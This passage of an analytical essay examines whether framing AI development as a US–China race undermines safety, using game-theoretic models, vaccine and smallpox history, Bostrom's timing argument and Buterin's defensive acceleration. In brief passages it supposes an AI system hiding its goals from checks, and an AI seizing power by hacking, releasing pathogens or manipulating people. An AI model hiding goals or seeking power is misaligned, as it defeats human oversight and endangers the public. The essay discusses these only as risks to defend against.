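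The same framing also supports opposite policies, because a government that believes it is in a race still has to decide whether selling chips helps it win. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Nvidia's Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to allow sales of one chip, the H20, to China. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips.

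### Is there a finish line?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", the White House compared AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers did this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

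Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They think AI research leaks more easily.

Their argument is weakest for AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a lasting lead, but even a temporary lead can matter. Suppose China is six months behind and AI makes research ten times as fast. China still reaches every milestone six months after the United States, but in those six months the United States makes as much progress as would once have taken five years.

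Whether that would be decisive depends on how quickly a country could turn research into weapons or industry. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's submarines and missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect them.

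Much of the official language describes a more ordinary contest. The Action Plan's opening says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* defends the word "race" but says the contest is over how societies think, work and make decisions, rather than over a single superweapon. This rivalry may well be real and important. But if no single moment decides it, a country that spends three more months testing a model loses roughly three months of advantage, not the whole contest. The Moon comparison makes a short delay look much more harmful than that.

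### Is China racing?

American alarm about an AI race dates from a 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal doesn't show what kind of AI China most wants. Kyle Chan told a House committee that the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Chinese companies usually compete on price, quantity and speed to market, and are pursuing different commercial strategies rather than carrying out one central plan.

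Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in one passage that the race to build AI with general human abilities is real but mostly between American companies.

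But Chan also testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

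The emphasis on adoption is also hard to interpret. According to Chan, Chinese developers are short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. A country that wanted to race but couldn't get enough chips would also concentrate on cheap models and practical uses. There is fairly good evidence that Beijing hasn't publicly committed to such a race, but little evidence about what it would do with more chips. From this record, American officials could reasonably put the chance that China would be careful at either 40% or 70%, and in the stag hunt above that difference is enough to change the outcome.

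### The best case for racing

The strongest argument for racing is that a country can use its lead to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, which Rendall and colleagues call a reasonable fear. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then "cash in" part of it, for example by putting more work into alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the most dangerous stage. Washington could also negotiate international safety rules from that position. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests largely in energy, chips and data centres, so he profits if people follow his advice, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

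Armstrong's model partly supports him. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe success would be. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4. But if talk of winning also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety falls back to 0.2. The relevant enmity is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to cut its own safety to overtake. If an American campaign convinced Chinese leaders that an American victory would ruin them, it could therefore cancel the benefit of the longer lead.

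Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

A more practical argument is that fear of China wins political support. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets proposals through. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Concern about AI itself led the Biden administration to order basic safety reporting, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Someone who mainly wants money for protective technology might therefore talk about China too.

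In September 2026, the US government faced a choice between protecting its lead in AI and slowing down for safety. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and signs of agreement from Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Trump refused the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he also argued that winning would help address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but didn't want to lose the American lead.

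This makes Aschenbrenner's plan look less likely to work, because Trump gave the lead as a reason not to slow down. But race framing may not have caused the refusal. Trump also dismissed the AI companies' concerns as "a hoax", and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to use a lead to guard against it, whether or not there is a rival.

### From words to safety

The clearest link between race framing and safety comes from the American military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems and described military AI as a race that speed wins. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth openly accepts less assurance about AI systems in exchange for speed, and gives the race as the reason. His statement is about how the armed forces use AI, so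 it doesn't show what AI companies do in their own research.

The effect of calling AI development a race on how companies handle safety is an inference. Arbel and Tokson think that without race-based policy, developers would spend more time testing their systems, if only to avoid liability. They also suggest that the race may just give companies an excuse to neglect safety. If so, a company that stopped talking about China would behave much as before, since American companies would still compete with each other for customers and investors. In Gan's model, companies race for a commercial prize without any foreign rival.

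Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, including by allowing some sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. They take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently been racing, despite its language. If so, officials may sometimes use race framing to justify light regulation they wanted anyway.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't separate these explanations because every pair of participants heard the same story about competing for "technological supremacy". A researcher could repeat the game with the same payoffs but describe it to half the pairs as a joint project. If those pairs chose unsafe development less often, the description alone would have changed their behavior, although officials and executives might respond differently.

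## Does rivalry starve protective technology or pay for it?

Companies that race may neglect the safety of their own AI systems. Vaccines, outbreak detection and other measures that protect society have the further problem that whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit, which would be true even without a race. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A published vaccine design and the absence of an outbreak are both public goods. Everyone wants such things to exist but would prefer somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding.

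### Best efforts and weakest links

The temptation to free ride depends on how people's efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examined two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so a second, worse vaccine design adds nothing to a good one. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when an outbreak spreads from the one country that failed to contain it. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) similarly separates global public goods that one country or a small group can supply from those that depend on the states contributing least.

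Suppose a vaccine design costs 6 to develop and is worth 10 to each of two countries, A and B. The table gives A's result first.

| | B develops it | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A develops it** | 4, 4 | 4, 10 |
| **A waits** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a vaccine design costs 6 to develop and is worth 10 to each of two countries, A and B, whichever of them develops it. A should develop it if B won't, and wait if B will. If neither knows the other's plans, they are in equilibrium when each develops it with a probability of 40%, because waiting is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as developing (10 − 6 = 4). That leaves a 36% chance that nobody develops the vaccine. With ten countries in the same position, the chance rises to about 57%, even though the design is then worth 100 in total and still costs only 6.

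Now suppose that outbreak containment costs each country 6 and gives each 10 only if both pay. A country that pays alone loses 6, and a country that refuses gets nothing, so neither can free ride. This is a stag hunt, and A should pay if it is more than 60% sure that B will.

Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the predicted pattern.

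Potential funders are most tempted to wait for someone else when a single funder could provide the protection. Sandberg argues, however, that somebody will probably take a beneficial step. This argument is strongest when potential funders disagree about the benefits or care about strangers, because one enthusiast can then fund the protection.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A country in a race also cares about its position relative to its rival. If it subtracts a fraction *α* of the rival's gain, a protective programme is worth

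own gain − cost − *α* × rival's gain.

A programme might be worth 10 to each side and cost its builder 6. If the builder counts only its own gain, it gets 10 − 6 = +4 and goes ahead. If it also subtracts half the rival's gain, it gets 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 and doesn't. The programme breaks even when the builder subtracts 40% of the rival's gain (*α* = 0.4).

The next table keeps the cost at 6 and *α* at one half, and varies how much the rival gains. The numbers are only illustrations.

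| Programme | Own gain | Rival's gain | Worth to the builder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published vaccine design | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Repairs to software that the rival uses less | 10 | 5 | +1.5 |
| New control systems in the builder's own waterworks | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| Missile shield that weakens the rival | 10 | −4 | +6 |

Rivalry does not harm programmes that benefit only their builder, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, air cleaning in a country's own hospitals or a company's security against thieves. It makes a missile shield more attractive because the shield hurts the rival. A builder can also make a vaccine programme worthwhile again by keeping the design secret, which restores its worth to the builder to +4 but cuts the total benefit from 20 to 10.

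Rivalry also undermines outbreak containment. If both sides pay, each has a net gain of 4 but subtracts half of the other's gain, leaving 2. If B pays and A refuses, B wastes 6, and A counts half of that as a gain of 3. A therefore prefers to refuse even when it is certain that B will pay, so rivalry has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma that reassurance alone can't solve.

But rivalry can also add a reward. If developing the published vaccine first brings prestige or influence worth 3, its value rises from −1 to +2. People who think rivalry encourages the development of protective technology are assuming that such rewards are common and large.

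### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. In May, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which eventually committed roughly $18 billion to developing, making and buying vaccines. It paid for factories before trials had finished, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. Russia approved its own vaccine on 11 August, before the large-scale trial had started, and named it Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the United States followed nine days later.

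Governments shared COVID-19 vaccines unevenly. By the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for that year, partly because India had restricted vaccine exports during its own outbreak.

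This looks like rivalry paying for protection, but self-interest explains most of it. A vaccine design can help everyone, while a dose given to an American can't also go to a Ghanaian, so rich countries could buy a benefit that stayed at home. American output was about $21 trillion a year. Sparing the country a loss of 1% of that output for a single month would almost have repaid the $18 billion, whether or not Russia and China had vaccines. Rivalry left a clearer mark on Sputnik V, which Russia approved early at the expense of testing. (Interim trial results later suggested that the vaccine worked well, although some scientists questioned the data.)

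### Smallpox

Smallpox is a better test because the main contributors were rivals. In May 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease, which was killing about 2 million people a year. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine annually. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) recounts that the United States was backing a WHO campaign against malaria that had no role for the Soviets, and showed little enthusiasm for a Soviet initiative. WHO adopted the goal anyway. Without American support, the programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff.

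President Lyndon Johnson reversed the American position in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, experts had come to see smallpox as an easier target, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show that the United States could cooperate. His officials told anti-communist audiences that disease and poverty were the best breeding ground for communism.

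The properly funded campaign began in 1967, and the last endemic case occurred in 1977. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States spent $32 million. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year to control smallpox at home, so the savings from eradication covered the $32 million in about two years.

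Those savings make the earlier refusal hard to justify even on competitive grounds. They come to at least $150 million over ten years. If an official had expected the Soviets to save just as much, and had counted three-quarters of the Soviet savings as an American loss, the programme would still have been worth $37.5 million, more than it cost.

Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox at more than 400 times the costs. He argues that free riding should not have been a problem in theory, but raising the money was still hard and the campaign "very nearly failed". Two of his reasons, as summarised in *Smallpox and Global Governance*, are that each rich country expected another to pay and that no strong lobby was pressing for eradication. The two superpowers did not bear most of the cost. The Center for Global Development, a think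 tank, counts $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the countries where smallpox was still endemic. CSIS gives a lower figure for contributions, $64 million, of which $28 million came from 40 countries other than the superpowers.

Rivalry therefore delayed the campaign and later helped to fund it. WHO had set up the programme in 1959, eight years before it had proper funding. If an earlier start had moved the whole campaign forward by eight years, it would have prevented about 16 million deaths. This estimate is probably too high, because some WHO officials doubted eradication was possible and malaria was taking up their attention. The Cold War was under way both when Washington refused and when it agreed, so rivalry can't by itself explain the change. Johnson also needed a disease that experts thought they could beat and an audience of newly independent countries whose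 goodwill he wanted.

Once both sides had joined, they worked together closely. Only the Soviet Union could make enough vaccine, and the United States supplied much of the money. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of samples. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Donald Henderson, the American who led the programme, settled it privately with his Soviet counterparts. Neither country could have won by eradicating smallpox alone, because the disease could return from any country where it survived.

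AI safety work gives rivals fewer opportunities of this kind. A country can win friends by sending vaccines, but a method that makes a rival's most powerful model more reliable also makes that model more useful. Such a method belongs in the first row of the table above, unless its developer fears the rival's accidents more than the rival's success.

### Can AI build the defences?

Some people who accept that protection is behind conclude that AI should advance faster, because it can do the defensive research. An AI that designs vaccines or repairs software could help defenders who now lack money or experts. The Course Correct, a blog, argues for giving security professionals the best AI tools and making vaccines widely available, and mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, a programme meant to speed up protection in biology. But it warns against relying on innovation alone. In one of its invented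 examples, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour had not used its biological weapons because an outbreak might spread back across its own border, and the walls remove that risk.

Timing is also a problem, because research is only part of the work. In the waterworks example, protection takes 10 months and cheap copies arrive after 6, which leaves 4 months of exposure. Suppose 4 of the 10 months are research and the other 6 are testing and installation. If AI makes only the research ten times as fast, the work takes 6.4 months and the exposure falls to 0.4 months. But faster AI also helps the followers. If they catch up in 3 months instead of 6, the exposure is 3.4 months, only slightly less than the original 4. If they need only 1 month, it rises to 5.4 months.

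Covid-19 shows how little of a vaccine's development time can go to designing it. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the genome's release, and the United States authorised the vaccine about 11 months later. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made little difference unless it also sped them up. AI should help more with software repairs, which need no clinical trials, though somebody still has to check that a repair doesn't shut down equipment the software controls, such as pumps.

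This checking may become the main bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of producing work with AI keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. In the model, companies then find it profitable to deploy work that nobody has properly checked. Using AI to check other AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. The paper recommends that governments treat the means of verification as a public good. Its argument is theoretical, and automatic checks already work well for some problems, such as checking mathematical proofs. They work less well for detecting whether an AI system is hiding its goals.

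### Bostrom on when to slow down

Nick Bostrom has argued both sides of this question. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he warned that faster AI development would leave less time to prepare, and less time for institutions and international coordination to improve. He expected openness to speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety research was probably fairly open already. But he kept his 2002 view that superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

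In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to the harms of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, immediate development raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

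That calculation compares building now with never building. When Bostrom lets people choose the date, he often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which progress slows. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

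The two papers are compatible, but the second depends on something that, according to the first, a race may destroy. In 2017, Bostrom imagined a control method that needed six months of work after the rest of the system was finished. In a close race, a developer that stopped to do this work might lose the lead to a less careful one.

Gan's model illustrates how strong the pressure could be. People with 40 years left have about a 0.2% chance of dying in an average month. If we ignore discounting, another month's pause is worthwhile in Bostrom's model when it raises the chance of success by more than that, for example from 80% to 80.2%. In Gan's model, a racing company needs the same pause to reduce hazard by about 8.3%, equivalent to raising the chance of success from 80% to almost 87%. That threshold is about 40 times as high, though the models make different assumptions. A company could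 therefore adopt the fast half of Bostrom's plan but decide that the pause is not worthwhile.

The pause also does more for AI safety than for vaccines or waterworks. Bostrom accepts that systems just short of full capability could spread the means to make biological weapons, and in his model this added danger shortens the best pause. Outside the model, the same danger is a reason to build society's defences before the pause begins.

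Bostrom's results depend on counting only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations may accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, as he showed in 2003. He says that the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't by itself imply any policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as moving research into secret military projects. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as mostly favouring haste, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

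### What governments, companies and foundations spend

Protective programmes receive far less money than work on AI capabilities, but the available figures are hard to compare. The examples below come from the funders' own announcements.

| Who pays | For what | Amount | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US health department | mRNA vaccine projects | Nearly $500 million | Value of projects it began winding down in August 2025 |
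| British government and partners | Research on AI alignment | £15 million in July 2025, about £27 million by February 2026 | Fund for research grants |
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation | Technical AI safety research | $40 million | Grants planned in February 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health and "AI resilience" | $25 billion | Pledge made in October 2025 |
| Meta | Data centres, servers and other equipment | About $72 billion | Spending in 2025 |

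Meta's spending was 1,800 times Open Philanthropy's planned grants. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because Meta's equipment also runs its social networks and advertising, and will last several years. One foundation's grants are also a small part of all safety work, which includes AI companies' own safety teams. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge could give the opposite impression, but it covers curing diseases as well as protection against AI, and it counts money promised rather than spent.

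The US government withdrew funding from quickly adaptable vaccines while describing AI as a race with China, so rivalry doesn't seem to reliably lead governments to fund protective technology. The health department cited doubts about mRNA vaccines as its reason, so rivalry may not have caused the cuts.

A fairer comparison would measure the share of staff and computing power that each AI company gives to safety. Gan's figure for safety research is an assumption, and OpenAI's estimate of what its extra monitoring costs covers only one safety task. Even a reliable measure of that share would leave out spending on protection at hospitals and waterworks, whose owners pay for it themselves and rarely record it as a response to AI.

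## Can better protection calm a race, or does it start a new one?

Protective technology can affect how fast rivals develop AI as well as how much harm a disaster does. Companies that see safety research catching up may wait for it, or they may speed up because they think a better-protected world can survive a faster race. A state's protection can also frighten rival states.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

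*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the frontier is above the threshold.

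A firm's profit rises by *α* for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, *β*, for each unit of its rival's. Both firms' profits therefore grow by *α* − *β* a year if both race at full speed, and by *g*(*α* − *β*) a year if both pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other at the threshold, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it. With a discount rate *r*, each unit of today's profit is worth

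1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace, and 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race.

Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left-hand side is the yearly risk of losing everything, and the right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. If *α* − *β* is 0.10 and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), pacing is worthwhile only once the hazard reaches 0.05, or about 5% a year. If safety work speeds up to *g* = 0.8, a hazard of 0.02 is enough, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth.

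Firms that meet this condition can sustain pacing, but they can also get stuck in a race. When both slow down, each loses some growth from its own development and recovers part of it because its rival is also slower. A firm that slows down alone recovers nothing. If its rival will race whatever happens, even a firm that is ahead gains from restraint only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*. (A firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety at all by slowing down, since the rival pushes the frontier past the threshold anyway.)

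The table shows both bars for *α* = 0.20 and *β* = 0.10.

| Speed of safety progress | Firms can't sustain pacing | Either pacing or racing can last | Pacing can last, but all-out racing can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *g* = 0.5 | Hazard below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Above 0.10 |
| *g* = 0.8 | Hazard below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Above 0.04 |

With a hazard of 0.07 and *g* = 0.5, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Raising *g* to 0.8 at the same hazard removes all-out racing as a stable outcome, so the firms depend less on trusting each other. This is the best argument that protection calms a race.

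The calming effect weakens if safety has already fallen far behind. Two evenly matched firms above the threshold would have to pause until safety caught up, earning no extra growth while still facing the danger. At a hazard of 0.07 and a discount rate of 20% a year, they would accept a pause of up to about 1.1 years when *g* is 0.5, and about 2.8 years when *g* is 0.8. If the wait is longer, they keep racing. A firm with a large lead has another reason to keep going, because waiting for safety also lets its rival catch up. Pacing is even harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress from each other.

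Even very fast safety progress may not be enough to calm a race. In the constant-hazard case, both bars shrink to zero as *g* approaches 1, because the full danger begins as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold. In that case, if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, racing firms rise above the threshold very slowly and the danger takes years to build up. They therefore have little to lose or gain by slowing down.

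With the same growth and discount rates, all-out racing can last at *g* = 0.5 if each unit of capability above the threshold (the amount a firm achieves in a year at full speed) adds no more than about 5.3 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As *g* approaches 1, this limit falls only to 2 points. If the hazard rises by less than 2 points per unit, a race therefore remains possible at any speed of safety progress below the firms' own top speed.

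### Protection that makes speed look affordable

Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel safer to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Later research on seat belts mostly found a much smaller effect. Risk compensation could still be a problem in AI, since a company might release a model sooner if hospitals and power grids could withstand more attacks.

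Fudenberg and Koh's model captures part of this worry, since a lower hazard makes racing more attractive. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.06, just above the 0.05 needed for pacing to last. Governments then harden enough infrastructure to halve the hazard above the threshold, to 0.03, and pacing collapses. The firms' risk of disaster over ten years rises from zero to 26%. But if the firms had already been racing, the same protection would have cut that risk from 45% to 26%.

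Whether protection backfires therefore depends on whether companies are showing restraint that they could abandon. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed some restraint, but they lasted days or weeks, and no company has held its models to a threshold for years while safety caught up. So the present looks closer to the case where companies have no restraint to lose, and in that case the extra protection is well worth having. The danger of backfiring would grow if companies agreed to pace themselves.

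Protection can also raise the threshold instead of limiting the damage beyond it. In the example, halving the hazard still allows pacing if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the firms then give up half as much growth by pacing. Real measures are hard to sort this way. A vaccine platform might make a model with some biological skill safe to release, which raises the threshold, or it might only reduce deaths if someone misuses the model.

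The model leaves out at least three other ways in which compensation could work:

- Its firms know the true hazard. If executives believe that a new safeguard has halved a hazard of 0.06, but it actually does nothing, they may start racing and face the full 45% risk. Overrated protection is worse than none in this case.
- Nobody in it pays for protection, because *g* is fixed from outside. A real company might cut its own safety budget when a government raises spending. Racing companies in Gan's model respond to compulsory safety research by spending more on capability too, though this offsets only part of the benefit.
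- Its firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A vaccine stockpile that saved millions of people but left the responsible company bankrupt wouldn't make that company any bolder.

The last of these is a reason for optimism about protecting the public. Risk compensation happens only when the decision-maker feels safer, and society can protect people without protecting the company that endangers them.

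Firms also compensate for better protection in the pacing outcome, though less obviously. When *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms that follow the threshold speed up from 0.5 to 0.8 as well, so the entire gain in protection goes into faster development. This is harmless in the model because everyone can see exactly where the threshold is. In practice, a company that misjudged the threshold would have less time to notice its mistake.

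### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants society to speed up protection instead of relying on a slowdown. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes it as a path between unrestrained development and government control of AI. Buterin developed the idea further in *d/acc* (2025). His argument has roughly four premises:

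1. Slowing technology down is expensive and doesn't last. Technology and growth have done much more good than harm, and unless a totalitarian government enforces the slowdown, whoever cheats gets ahead.
2. Some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and people can choose which to build.
3. Freedom does better where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a period of wars and then rule by the strongest, perhaps by someone who first came forward as a protector.
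4. Central authorities can themselves cause the danger. His examples include the possibility that government-funded research caused Covid-19, and the World Health Organization's delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne.

He concludes that people should hurry to build protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He imagines pocket devices that detect a new virus in the air, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. An AI system that tried to take power would probably hack computers, release a pathogen or manipulate people, so he wants a defence against each.

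Buterin says little about how better protection would affect a race, but in Armstrong's model a leader can take more safety precautions when its rival has less to fear from losing. Secure networks and resilient supplies would reduce that fear. The rivals would not have to trust each other, but the protection would have to hold against a rival with more advanced AI, which would be difficult.

Buterin offers two replies to the objection he found most compelling. The objection is that if AI reaches human level in three years and superintelligence three years after that, there won't be time to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow the danger down.

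Buterin's first proposal is legal liability. Users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers could all have to pay for harm their systems cause. He also suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI takes it over and uses it in a catastrophe. A waterworks or laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure its systems, which partly solves the problem of who pays for protection. But many owners couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and liability does nothing about militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely to cause one.

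If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover all of the chips or none, so that no army could quietly exempt itself. This concedes part of his first premise, since a pause is a slowdown. He calls both liability and the pause temporary measures, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. Defensive acceleration then becomes a programme for using the time that a pause provides.

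Another objection is that some attacks have no affordable defence. No city can protect itself cheaply against nuclear weapons, and countries have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. Buterin has answered that strong defences in some areas can make up for weak ones elsewhere. A critic replied that computer security, for example, does not stop a plague.

Which of them is right depends on whether an attacker needs just one method to succeed or all of them. Suppose defences against hacking, pathogens and manipulation each independently stop 90% of attempts. An attacker who tries all three methods and needs only one to succeed has a 27% chance of causing disaster. An attacker who needs all three to succeed in sequence has a 0.1% chance. Removing the defence against pathogens raises those chances to 100% and 1%. Buterin's answer is therefore good for an AI system that must steal money and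 computing power before it can do anything else, but poor for a terrorist group that already has a laboratory.

Critics also doubt that small groups can keep up, because a large organisation can build anything a small one can, and more. Even solar panels, which let a household make its own electricity, come from huge factories with long supply chains. The natural reply is that people need to be able to use and check a defence locally, even if they can't manufacture it. A town can run its own air filters without knowing how to make the fans. But relying on large manufacturers still gives them power over everyone else, which Buterin hoped to avoid.

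He prefers protective technology to be open source partly for this reason, and partly because he thinks proprietary projects encourage the attitude that "OUR TEAM must win this critical industry!" That attitude draws attention away from whether the protection will arrive in time.

### Why a shield can frighten a rival

In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained when defensive measures alarm other states. In his account, it depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a rival can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

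| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression is tempting |
| **Rivals can't tell them apart** | States alarm each other, but may all be able to feel secure | Every state's preparations threaten the others, and striking first looks attractive |

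Missile defence is purely defensive, but it can be highly dangerous because it helps a country that strikes first much more than one that is attacked first. Suppose two countries each have 2,000 nuclear warheads, and one builds a shield that can stop 200. If the other country launches all its warheads in a surprise attack, 1,800 get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90% of the other side's warheads, only 200 are left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

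The other country could find this intolerable even if it doesn't believe an attack is planned. To be sure 200 warheads could still get through after a first strike, it would have to double its arsenal to 4,000. Its rival would then see 2,000 new warheads and might build a bigger shield.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop this spiral with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and two years later they agreed to cut this to one site. Even if all 100 remaining interceptors worked perfectly, half of the 200 surviving warheads in the example would get through. That should be more than enough to deter a first strike, so agreeing to remain vulnerable to retaliation made both countries safer.

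The treaty also had to cover radars, because a radar that gives early warning of an attack can also help guide interceptors. Satellite images could show a radar's location but not its purpose, so the negotiators used location as a rough guide and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and admitted in 1989 that this broke the treaty.

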